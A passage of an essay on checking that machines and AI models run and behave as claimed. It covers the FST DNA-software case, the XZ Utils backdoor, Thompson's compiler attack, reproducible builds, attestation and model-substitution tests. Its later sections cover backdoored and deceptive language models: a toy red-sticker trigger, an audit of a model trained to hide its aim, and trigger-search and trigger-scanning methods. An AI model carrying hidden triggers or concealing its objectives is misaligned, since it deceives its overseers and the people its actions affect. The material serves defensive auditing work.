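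The theorem matters little for the robots on sale today. Its proof assumes that the machine has at least one operation that harms humans, and a designer can remove some of those operations, for example by fitting weaker motors. The language model that chooses a robot's actions is hard to check mainly because it calculates with billions of numbers whose meaning nobody has written down. Undecidability is a lesser obstacle, because the model performs a fixed number of steps each time it calculates the next piece of an answer, and then stops.

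### A step that nobody had disclosed

Reading the code worked in a case involving New York City's crime laboratory. In 2011 the laboratory began using its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), to analyse mixtures of DNA from several people. FST calculated a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the defendant contributed to the mixture, divided by its probability if he did not. A ratio above 1 counts against the defendant. The laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* (2017). When defence lawyers asked for the source code, the laboratory refused, saying the code was proprietary.

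Kevin Johnson faced a federal charge of gun possession after police found two pistols in his former girlfriend's apartment. The DNA software FST gave a ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that in July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled the source code relevant and let the defence examine it under an order that kept it secret from everyone else.

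Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defence, found a function in FST that discarded data. FST compared DNA at 15 places in the genome and multiplied the results. The function removed a place from the calculation whenever the DNA variants found there had a combined frequency of 97% or more in any one of four population groups. According to Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, this contradicted the method the laboratory had described in testimony and peer-reviewed publications. The laboratory had changed FST in 2011 without telling the state's forensic science commission, which had already approved it. A laboratory official later stated that the change had not affected the program's methodology.

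Judge Caproni released the code to the public in October 2017, and ProPublica published it. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues then ran FST with the function switched on and off, using the 439 mixtures of known origin from the laboratory's own validation study. The function discarded data in 104 of them. To see how this could affect innocent people, they compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people whose DNA was not in it.

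| Result in 28,000 comparisons with people who had not contributed | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio wrongly above 1 | 23 | 23 |
| Of these, ratio above 10 (the laboratory's "moderate" support or stronger) | 5 | 9 |

So the hidden step made the evidence look stronger against some of the innocent people whom FST wrongly implicated, although it did not increase their number, at least in this sample. Five comparisons changed from correct to wrongly incriminating, and about as many changed the other way. These numbers are small, but Matthews and colleagues reasonably point out that an affected defendant would have had no way of knowing.

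The step would have been hard to discover by testing. Scientists generally hold that even a mixture of known origin has no true likelihood ratio to compare with the program's output, so a tester who saw a ratio of 40 had no reason to expect 15. But the step was obvious in the source code. The function is named CheckFrequencyForRemoval, and a comment above it, in plain English, describes it as removing data over the limit. Whoever wrote it had not tried to disguise it, and the laboratory had kept it from outsiders only by withholding the code. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had deliberately tried to disadvantage defendants.

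The dispute continued after the code was published. The laboratory's parent agency told the judge that it would continue to defend FST and that critics had misunderstood the code, and ProPublica reported that the laboratory dismissed Adams's criticisms as cosmetic. Reading the code had established that the step existed, but dynamic analysis was needed to find out whether it mattered. Matthews and colleagues could do that analysis only because they had the published code and could switch one function off.

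### Code that its author wrote to be misread

Programmers who expect a hostile reader can hide things much better. The Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University founded, asks them to solve a simple task in C with code that looks innocent but secretly does something malicious. Earlier contests called for programs that miscounted votes or skimmed money from financial transactions. The 2015 contest took its task from arms control, where inspectors use software to check that an object is a real nuclear warhead. It received more than 40 entries (Craver, 2016, *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*).

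The judges looked for short, readable code whose malicious effect could pass as an honest mistake if discovered. Linus Åkesson, a Swedish programmer, won. Craver said that Åkesson's program "looks completely innocent, simple, short and readable", and that it could lead an inspector to accept a fake warhead as real. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, sponsored the contest. Its announcement, *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, notes that there were no standards for reviewing such code and no consensus on how best to develop trusted software.

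The contest shows that code can be short and clear and still mislead an expert who reads all of it. Wheeler (2020) came to the same view in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, and warned that the concern was not merely academic. In a mailing-list discussion, Wheeler distinguished such code from code that is obviously hard to read. A reviewer can ask the author to rewrite a tangled passage, but underhanded code is easy to misunderstand without noticing, so the reviewer has no reason to ask. The contest provides no estimate of how often an expert would be fooled, because the judges knew that every entry was malicious, and nobody mixed the entries with honest programs and gave them to unsuspecting reviewers.

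This is a problem for the simplest version of Liphardt's argument. A reader of OM1 can confirm in seconds what the paw-shaking lines do, but only if whoever wrote them was honest. If the reader already trusts the author that far, reading the code adds less than it seemed to. It is harder to hide behaviour from a cautious analyser, because the analyser doesn't rely on expectations about what innocent code looks like, but it checks only the properties that someone has specified. If a flaw could plausibly be an honest mistake, a reader who finds it still doesn't know whether to distrust everything else the author wrote.

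The code that developers publish alongside AI models has the same problem. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that malicious code of this kind, which acts when somebody trains the model further, evaded code auditing. AI readers may not solve this, since their successes in the previous section were in finding vulnerabilities, which is a different task from recognising code written to mislead reviewers.

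### The half-second that exposed XZ Utils

On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, a software developer, published evidence on a security mailing list that recent releases of XZ Utils, a compression tool, contained a backdoor (Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). On some Linux systems, the program that lets administrators log in over a network loads code from XZ Utils. The backdoor interfered with those logins and would probably have let an attacker in.

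Freund, by his own account not a security researcher, began with dynamic analysis rather than a review of XZ Utils, and turned to the code once he knew where to look. Over several weeks he had noticed that logins on his test systems used too much processing power and that a tool for detecting memory errors was reporting problems. On his machine, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoored version, compared with 0.3 before. He traced the delay to the compression library and at first assumed that someone had tampered with the copy in Debian, a version of Linux, before realising that the original project was compromised.

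The person who would normally have caught a malicious change was the one making it. An account in the name of Jia Tan had long contributed to XZ Utils. In June 2022, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, other accounts complained about slow progress and urged Lasse Collin, who ran the project as a hobby, to hand over some of the work. Collin replied that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". Jia Tan later created and signed the two releases that contained the backdoor. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) describes this as an attack on the whole open-source development process as well as on the code.

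Reading the public repository carefully might not have been enough either. Part of the backdoor was in the release files that Linux distributions download and build, but not in the repository, where people normally read the code. Collin, writing under his online name, explains that the malicious files in the repository are harmless without the missing part (Larhzu (2024), in *xz backdoor*). Even a perfect checker, which Rice proved impossible, could therefore have examined the whole repository and correctly reported that it contained no working backdoor.

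Freund caught the backdoor early, when few Linux distributions had adopted the affected releases, mostly in pre-release versions. This was partly luck, since a backdoor that ran half a second faster might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Having the source code public did make the response easier, because Freund could trace the problem to its origin without anyone's permission and other people could check his account against the same files. Two months later, Collin published a clean release and his notes on reviewing the project.

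An attacker exploited a difference between the code people read and the code they ran, which comparing the release files with the repository would have exposed. But this comparison can't reveal every backdoor. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert one that appears in neither the release files nor the repository.

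## How can a user tell that the machine runs the published code?

Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an existing binary of the compiler to build the next version. Thompson's attack uses this loop. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), his Turing Award lecture, introduces the attack with a harmless example. Suppose programmers want the C compiler to accept \v as a code for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source code, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the 11 in the source code with \v, because the installed binary already contains the number and will copy it into every later version.

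A backdoor can survive in the same way after it is deleted from the source code. Thompson added two pieces of code to the compiler. One detected the source code of the Unix login program and made the resulting binary accept a password that he knew. The other detected the compiler's own source code and added both pieces to the resulting binary. He compiled this version, installed it and deleted both pieces from the source. From then on, people could read all the source code of the compiler and the login program, recompile both with the installed compiler, and still get a login program that let Thompson in. He concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and added that such tampering gets harder to detect the closer it is to the hardware.

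Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. Wheeler writes that nobody there noticed, but a set of online notes titled *Trusting Trust* repeats a story that someone saw the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Criminals have since used part of the idea in Win32.Induc, a virus discovered in 2009 that infected compilers for the Delphi language and, through them, every program they compiled.

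### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's defence, diverse double-compiling, requires a second compiler (T) in addition to the suspect binary (A) and its published source code (S). In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2010) credits the idea to a 1998 post by Henry Spencer and describes its first public demonstration.

1. Compile S with A. The output should be identical to A. If it isn't, something in the build process is out of control, and the comparison in step 4 will fail too.
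2. Compile S with T, and call the output X. X will look quite different from A, because T translates programs in its own way. But if S really is A's source code, X should behave just as A does.
3. Compile S with X, and call the output Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A lacks Thompson's additions, X and A are two translations of the same program, so they must produce the same output from the same input, and Y equals A. If A contains the additions, it still passes step 1 because it puts them back. But nobody used A to make X or Y, so Y lacks the additions and step 4 shows that it differs from A.

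This reasoning depends on some assumptions. Neither T nor the computer running the test may contain a trigger that plants the same change, though T may be malicious in other ways. T must also interpret everything in S as S requires, and steps 1 and 3 must use the same settings for any option that affects the output. Finally, the compiler that S describes must always produce the same output from the same input, so it can't, for example, write the current time into its binaries. Wheeler suggests choosing a T from different developers, or one much older than A, since an attacker could hardly have prepared T for a compiler that didn't exist yet.

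Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), explains why people don't use compiler T for everything, even if they trust it more. T may be slow or lack features, and an attacker would then only have to corrupt T. Comparing the results means the attacker has to corrupt both compilers. The dissertation also extends the method to compilers that were built with a different compiler.

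A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source code. The source code may contain a backdoor, so somebody still has to read it.

### Reproducible builds

Few users will ever test a compiler, and Wheeler expected trusted organisations to do it for them and publish the results. People can share the work of checking ordinary programs in the same way if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone can turn the same source code into an identical binary. Several groups that don't trust each other can then rebuild a program and publish the binary's hash, a short number calculated from the file. With a good hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If a user's copy has the published hash, the user knows that these groups all got a binary identical to it.

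Builds often differ for innocent reasons. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, blames mainly timestamps and the names of the folders in which people build, though he notes that there might be backdoors among the remaining differences. He has worked on the problem since 2014 for Debian, which has tens of thousands of packages. These were Debian's results in May 2026:

| Debian packages | Rebuilt identically |
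|---|---|
| Next release ("forky"), for Intel and AMD processors | 97.2% |
| Next release, for 64-bit Arm processors | 97.7% |
| Next release, packages that suit any processor | 98.3% |
| Current release ("trixie"), for Intel and AMD processors | 95.6% |
| Security updates to the current release, same processors | 82.7% |

The low figure for security updates comes from a small set, with only 15 failing sources, but people install these packages in a hurry. All these tests repeat the conditions of Debian's own builds. In an older test, Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates this work, deliberately varies the conditions. Of the next release's packages, 95.4% were reproducible in that test, 3.3% were not, and most of the rest failed to build.

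Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages from the next release if nobody can reproduce them, along with packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Debian (2026) acknowledged in a later message that there will be exceptions, and packages that were never reproducible can stay for now. Users can check their own computers for unreproducible packages with a small tool. Only 60 of the 2,268 packages on Levsen's example system were not reproducible, though an attacker needs just one of them.

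Python packages are in a much worse state, and many robot and AI programs depend on them. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, points out that Python's main package index has no defined way to do reproducible builds. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study by Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases from that index. They used two automatic rebuilding tools, and only 15.4% of rebuilds with one and 19.1% with the other were byte-for-byte identical to the published packages. They then wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless, and established equivalence for 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source code. This is useful, but users then have to trust that the program identifies harmless differences correctly.

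A build that was once reproducible may also stop being so. The same report describes a study of F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps. The researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions, published since 2018, that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They could rebuild 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, or about 78% overall. Most failures occurred because other software that the build needed was no longer available. An owner who wants to check a ten-year-old robot may face the same problem, so the maker would have to archive the build tools along with the code.

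People who rebuild a program to check it also have to start from the right source code. Rebuilding XZ Utils from its release files would have reproduced the backdoor hidden in them. If a maker can't repeat its own builds, inspectors have little way to check that its products run the code they reviewed, as British officials found when they examined Huawei's equipment.

### Signatures and public logs

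Most devices check a signature before installing an update. The maker calculates the update's hash and signs the hash with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. This shows that someone with the private key approved the file, but doesn't show what is in it. Jia Tan, for example, signed the backdoored releases of XZ Utils. A maker could also sign a special version for one customer, perhaps because a government demanded it, and nobody else would see that version.

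A transparency log makes it harder for a maker to secretly install a special version on a device. The log is a public list that its operator can add to, but nobody can remove entries without being noticed. If a device installs only releases whose hashes are in the log, the maker has to list the special version too, and outsiders can ask what it is.

The device can check that a release is in the log without downloading the whole list. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and continues until one value, the root, is left. To show that a release is among 1,048,576 entries (2^20), the operator sends 20 hashes. The device combines them with the hash of the release and checks that the result equals the root. Any change to an old entry would change the root. The operator could still show different lists to different people, so independent observers have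 to compare the roots they receive.

Web browsers already rely on such logs for the certificates that identify websites. The Go tools use one to check the source code of libraries they download, which helps anyone who builds OM1 from source. That log doesn't cover the ready-made OM1 binary that OpenMind recommends.

### From the file to the running machine

So far the user has learned that a particular file matches the published source code. The robot may be running a different one. In a measured boot, each program calculates the hash of the next program before starting it and records the hash in a security chip. The chip has a register that starts at zero when the machine is switched on, and software can't set it directly. Software can only extend it:

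new = H(old ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means writing one value after the other. Suppose a robot starts a bootloader (the small program that loads the operating system), then the operating system, then OM1. Real hashes are too long to work with by hand, so let the three components' hashes be 12, 45 and 80, and let the outer H be the remainder after division by 97.

| Component | Its hash | Old value and hash, joined | Remainder = new value |
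|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 12 | 0012 | 12 |
| Operating system | 45 | 1245 | 81 |
| OM1 | 80 | 8180 | 32 |

If someone alters the operating system so that its hash becomes 46, the register goes from 12 to 82 and then to 35. Starting the last two components in the opposite order gives a final value of 5. The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they start.

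The altered operating system can't remove itself from the record, because the bootloader recorded it before starting it. In this toy version, it could still change the register from 82 to the correct value, 32, by pretending to start a component with the hash 77. With SHA-256, finding a value that does this would take about 2^256 attempts. Nothing checks the first program to run, so users have to trust it. Manufacturers usually store it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

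Remote attestation lets someone else see the result. The person checking sends the machine a fresh random number, and the chip signs the register's value together with that number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The chip signs with a private key that should never leave it, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The person then uses the published binaries to calculate what the register should contain and compares that with the signed value. Reproducible builds connect those binaries to the source code.

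Attestation fails if an attacker extracts the key that signs the reports. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with Intel and AMD security features. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted keys that sign Intel's attestation reports, which let them forge reports. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a robot's owner always has, though a thief would need time to get it.

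### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is probably the best-known system that combines all these techniques for ordinary users. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the binary images of every production release of the server software, and the source code of some components that are important for security. It also records each release's measurements in a transparency log.

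Before the phone sends a request, it checks attestation reports from the servers. It then encrypts the request so that only servers whose software measurements match a release in the log can decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, which makes it harder for an attacker to steer one person's requests to a compromised server. Researchers can run the published software images on a Mac, and Apple offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

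Users still have to trust Apple with a great deal, because it designs the chip that signs the reports, issues the certificates, and writes the phone software that checks them. Apple doesn't publish most of the source code, so outsiders can't rebuild the images and have to study binaries instead. Apple says that it guards against physical tampering by inspecting the servers' components closely before sealing them, and that an outside observer watches a further check in the data centre.

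Liphardt offers the source code, but his article doesn't mention any way for the person on the pavement to check which binary is running. Apple gives the phone a way to check this, though it publishes little source code. Apple's promise is also narrower, since its checks are meant to keep requests private and don't show that the model's answer is correct or harmless.

### What attestation would miss in a robot

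Even a perfect attestation report from the Thor computer on an OpenMind robot would cover only the software that the Thor computer started. Unitree's motion program runs on a separate computer, PC1, which would need its own chip and report, and Unitree would have to publish the program's binary or at least its hash. The motor controllers also have their own firmware. The main computer can read a motor controller's version number, but altered firmware can return any version number.

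The report doesn't cover the sensors either. A program that stops for children won't stop if someone has tampered with the camera so that it shows an empty pavement.

The chip's report can also become outdated while the machine is running. The chip records programs when they start, but OpenMind's update service may replace them later. Unless the service also records every program it installs, the report will still describe the old versions. Someone who exploits a flaw in a running program can also change its behaviour without changing the file, and the report won't show the change.

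The pedestrian also needs to know that the report comes from the robot in front of them. The owner of an altered robot could forward the random number to an unaltered one elsewhere and return that robot's genuine answer. Preventing this requires a physical link between the chip and the body, such as a code on the robot's shell that identifies its key, and the owner must not be able to move the code or the chip to another robot.

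### Rules on a blockchain

OpenMind's robots fetch their rules from the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger. Liphardt calls the rules "immutable guardrails" and gives Asimov's Laws as an example. Thousands of computers hold copies of the ledger and agree on each addition, so nobody can quietly alter an old entry. If OpenMind stores a rule there, it can't later claim the rule was different, and anyone can read the text the robots are supposed to use.

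Even this depends on details that Liphardt doesn't give. Data on Ethereum usually sit inside a small program called a smart contract, whose author can let someone replace the text. The old text stays in the ledger's history, but a robot that starts up after the change would get the new one. A robot that reads the ledger through another company's server also relies on that server for accurate data, unless it checks the ledger's cryptographic proofs itself. A maker could get most of the benefit by putting a hash of the rules in a transparency log.

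The more serious problem is that a ledger can show that the text of a rule hasn't changed, but not that the planner, the part of the robot that chooses its actions, follows the rule. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to allow a human to come to harm. An ordinary program can check a speed limit by comparing two numbers, but it has no such test for "harm", so if OpenMind's robots use this law, a language model has to interpret it. Suppose someone asks the robot to carry hot tea across a room where a toddler is playing. The model may decide to go ahead, wait or refuse. Each choice is arguably consistent with the law, and the ledger would show the same text even if the robot spilled the tea on the toddler.

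To rely on the rules, a user would have to know that this robot downloaded them, that its software passed them unchanged to the model, and that the model followed them. Attestation and OM1's published code could help confirm the first two, but whether the model follows the rules depends on its weights.

### Which model is answering?

When the planner is a model on a company's server, the user can't be sure which weights it uses, since the company may have switched to a newer or cheaper model. The company may also have quantised the model, a common way to save money that stores each weight with fewer digits and slightly changes the model's answers. Asking the model for its name is not a reliable check, because models often get this wrong and the company can tell the model which name to give.

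If the model is open-weight, a user can run a copy of the published weights and compare its answers with those of the service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) by sending the same prompts to both and testing statistically whether the two sets of answers came from the same probability distribution. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across many kinds of alteration. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. This doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since a bug or an undisclosed setting could have the same effect.

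A provider that expects such tests can make them much harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) concludes that tests that use only the text of the answers are weak against quantised models and against providers that swap the model for only some requests. If a provider sends one request in ten to the cheaper model, the distribution of answers changes by only a tenth as much as if it sent them all. The user then needs about 100 times as many answers to detect the change, because random error falls only with the square root of the sample size. Tests work better if the provider also returns the probability the model assigned to each word, but many providers don't.

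Two copies of a model with identical weights can give different answers even when the random choice of words is switched off, so the simpler test of checking that their answers match often fails. The differences arise because computers round numbers. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two results when adding 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model does billions of such additions, and their order can depend on the type of processor and on how many other users' requests the server is handling at the same time. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

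Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025. The company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Few providers will accept this slowdown unless customers ask for reproducible answers. Even with this method, answers could still differ between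 types of processor.

*DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a method that tolerates the rounding. The provider and the checker agree on the random numbers used to choose each word. The checker then feeds the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model and checks, word by word, whether the copy would have made the same choice or nearly the same one. Honest providers deviate rarely, and only where the choice was close. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model with weights quantised to four bits from the original. If the provider also sends compressed records of the model's internal calculations, two tokens are enough.

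These methods require a copy of the weights, so they work only for open-weight models such as Qwen3 or for auditors to whom a company gives access. A robot owner who uses a closed model can only ask it a fixed set of questions every week and compare the answers with the earlier ones. That may reveal that the model has changed, but not which model it was originally. Attestation of the provider's servers could in principle show which model is running, but it would have the weakness that TEE.fail exposed.

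### Proving that a rule was followed without publishing it

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing source code may be the wrong starting point. They discuss decisions such as tax audits and visas, and claim that disclosing the code is "often neither necessary" nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. It isn't sufficient because even experts struggle to predict what a program does from its code, and people can still wonder whether the decision in their own case followed the published rule. Disclosure can also do harm, for example by helping tax cheats avoid an audit.

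Their main example is the US State Department's diversity visa lottery. In a shorter article, Kroll explains why published code can't show whether a computerised lottery was fair. A reader can confirm that the program uses a random number, but that number may depend on the time of day, network traffic or mouse movements, which nobody can recreate later. The published code would also look the same if an official had ignored the program and picked a friend.

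Kroll and colleagues propose instead that the agency prove what they call procedural regularity, meaning that it announced rules and applied them consistently. It can do this partly with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a secret without revealing it. An agency can add a long random string to the text of its audit rule and publish the hash of the two together. Nobody can work out the rule from the hash. But if a court later orders the agency to show the rule and the string, the judge can check that they produce the published hash, so the agency can't present a different rule.

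A zero-knowledge proof goes further and shows that a statement about the secret is true without ever revealing the secret. A small lottery can illustrate this, with a method that David Chaum and Torben Pedersen published in 1992. All the calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23. The agency chooses a secret number, x = 7, and publishes 2^7, which leaves 13. It then holds a public draw of balls, and each applicant gets a number that depends on the draw and on their application. One applicant's number is 3. Her ticket is 3^7, which leaves 2, and the lowest tickets win. The agency has to convince her that it used the same x for her ticket as for the published 13:

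1. The agency picks another secret number, k = 5, and sends her 2^5 and 3^5, which leave 9 and 13.
2. She replies with a number of her own choice, c = 3.
3. The agency sends s = k + c·x = 26. Powers of 2 and 3 repeat every 11 steps here, so it can reduce this to 4.
4. She checks that 2^4 equals 9 · 13^3 (both leave 16) and that 3^4 equals 13 · 2^3 (both leave 12).

A false ticket from the agency could have passed her check for at most one of the 11 possible values of c. The answer s doesn't reveal x, because k masks it. With numbers this small she could find x by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find x. The agency can't favour a friend, because it fixed x before the draw, and the applicants can't predict their tickets, because they don't know x.

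In principle, a proof of this kind can cover any calculation, including a neural network's, but producing one is slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving a full calculation by a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Later methods are faster, but OM1 allows the model on the robot 3.2 seconds to respond. The proof could come afterwards, which would suit an investigation better than it would suit someone meeting the robot on the pavement.

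Commitments are practical today. Unitree could publish a hash of its closed motion program with every release. After an accident, an investigator could demand the program and confirm that Unitree hadn't edited it since the release, though attestation would still have to show that the robot was running it. This would address part of the distrust of closed software without publishing any code. Someone would still have to examine the program to judge whether it was safe because, as Kroll and colleagues say of procedural regularity, applying a rule consistently doesn't make it a good rule.

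## What do a trained model's published weights reveal about its behaviour?

A neural network's program is easier to examine than its weights. Andrej Karpathy's llama2.c, a free program that runs Meta's Llama 2 models, has about 700 lines of C, which a competent programmer can read in an afternoon. But the same code runs a model with a backdoor as well as one without, because the two differ only in their weights, the file of numbers that the program loads.

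A network with a single unit is enough to show this. Suppose a robot calculates a score and drives on if the score is above zero:

score = a · (order to move) + b · (child ahead) + c · (red sticker in view)

Each input is 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it isn't.

| Weights a, b, c | Order only | Order and child | Order, child and sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −5, 0 | 1, drives | −4, stops | −4, stops |
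| 1, 0, 0 | 1, drives | 1, drives | 1, drives |
| 1, −5, 10 | 1, drives | −4, stops | 6, drives |

All three robots run the same line of code. Anyone who tests the second robot with a child-sized dummy will notice the problem. The third passes that test unless a red sticker, its trigger, is present. The published weights reveal the backdoor here because there are only three weights, each with a label. The Qwen3-30B model that OM1 can run on the robot has about 30 billion weights, none of them labelled.

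### X's recommender: code without weights

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, now called X, published much of the software that picks posts for its users' timelines. According to the company's engineering blog, the system selected about 1,500 candidate posts for a user, and a neural network with about 48 million weights estimated how likely the user was to like each one, reply to it, report it and so on. The code then multiplied each probability by a fixed number, which Twitter also published, and added up the results. The multiplier was 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and −369 for a report.

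Outsiders could learn something from this. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scored 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.01 · 13.5 = 0.235. If there was also one chance in a thousand that the user would report it, the score fell by 0.369, to below zero. So Twitter valued a reply 27 times as highly as a like, and a small risk of a report could sink a popular post. But the 20% came from the network, and Twitter published neither the network's weights nor its training data. Nobody outside the company could calculate the score of a real post, or find out whether the network gave higher probabilities to posts from one political party. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made much the same point that April in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

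Readers of Twitter's published code found labels that recorded whether a post's author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter's engineers removed the labels, which they said they had used only to collect statistics. Reading the code couldn't settle whether the system favoured Musk, because a network trained on people's clicks can learn to rank an author highly without any label in the code.

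In January 2026 X published a replacement for its earlier code. According to the documentation, X had removed every hand-engineered feature and now relied on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, adapted from xAI's Grok. As first published, the release lacked the production model's weights and the multipliers used to calculate the score. Outsiders could still see that the score was a weighted sum, but no longer how much a reply counted. The newer code describes a simpler system but reveals less about it, because X had moved behaviour from written rules into training. The same happens in a robot when a trained walking controller replaces a hand-written one.

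### What access to the inside is worth

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether auditors with different levels of access could uncover a hidden aim that had been trained into a language model. The model's training included documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to cater to these biases, including some that its training had never rewarded, and did not admit this when asked. Four teams that knew nothing about the aim then had three days to find out what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, failed.

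The experiment is weaker evidence for publishing weights than it seems. Only one team worked without the weights and training data, and the other three received both. Searching the training data was very productive, so the experiment doesn't show how much the weights alone would have helped.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, is a larger test, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too much to the user or secretly favouring a particular country. An AI agent investigates each model using different sets of tools. The agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well in separate tests did not make the agent more successful. Models that had learned their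 behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than models that had learned it from documents describing it.

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, November 2026) compared reading a network's weights with testing it as a black box. The networks, which had between 433 and 4,801 parameters each, decided whether a radiotherapy request needed a physicist's attention. The researchers planted flaws in 18 of them and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the hospital's rules and the weights as plain text, with no way to run code. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18, missing two of the three hidden triggers. It cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for an answer. Black-box testing was faster at finding flaws other than hidden triggers, and a program that compared each network's decisions with the written rules on about 400,000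 requests detected every flaw.

That last method works only if the correct behaviour can be written as a program, which is possible for four medical rules but not for a robot's conversation. Apart from that method, these results favour testing over inspection, at least with current tools. Published weights are still useful because they also allow better testing. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer as often as they like, change how randomly it picks words, or write the first half of its answer and see how it continues. The provider of a closed model can forbid all of this, or notice that somebody is testing.

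### Searching for a trigger by running the model

A backdoor is harder to find than a hidden aim, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about six billion billion four-token triggers. A common approach starts from the malicious output and searches for an input that produces it, using calculus to estimate at each step which change to the input would make that output more likely.

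The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 tested whether participants could recover the triggers planted in a language model. They were given the exact malicious texts, which made the task easier. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reports a recall of about 0.16, where recall measures how closely the guessed triggers matched the planted ones. Randomly sampled sentences scored about the same. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports 0.167 for the best search and 0.14 for random guessing. Random guessing scores above zero only because some word sequences match by accident.

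However, the same search scored 0.987 out of 1 for how well its phrases produced the malicious text, even though most of them were not the ones the organisers had planted. Many odd strings can push a language model towards a given output. Such strings may exist for a clean model too, so an auditor who finds one hasn't proved that anybody planted a backdoor. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) therefore add a separate step that rephrases the surrounding prompt without changing its meaning, to help distinguish real triggers from accidental ones. They call their results promising.

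A scanner from Microsoft does not need to know the malicious text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write whatever comes next, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often write out a training example, including the trigger.
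2. It collects fragments of text that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The model takes little account of the fragment when it processes the question, it becomes unusually certain about its next words, and its answer differs from the one it gives without the fragment.
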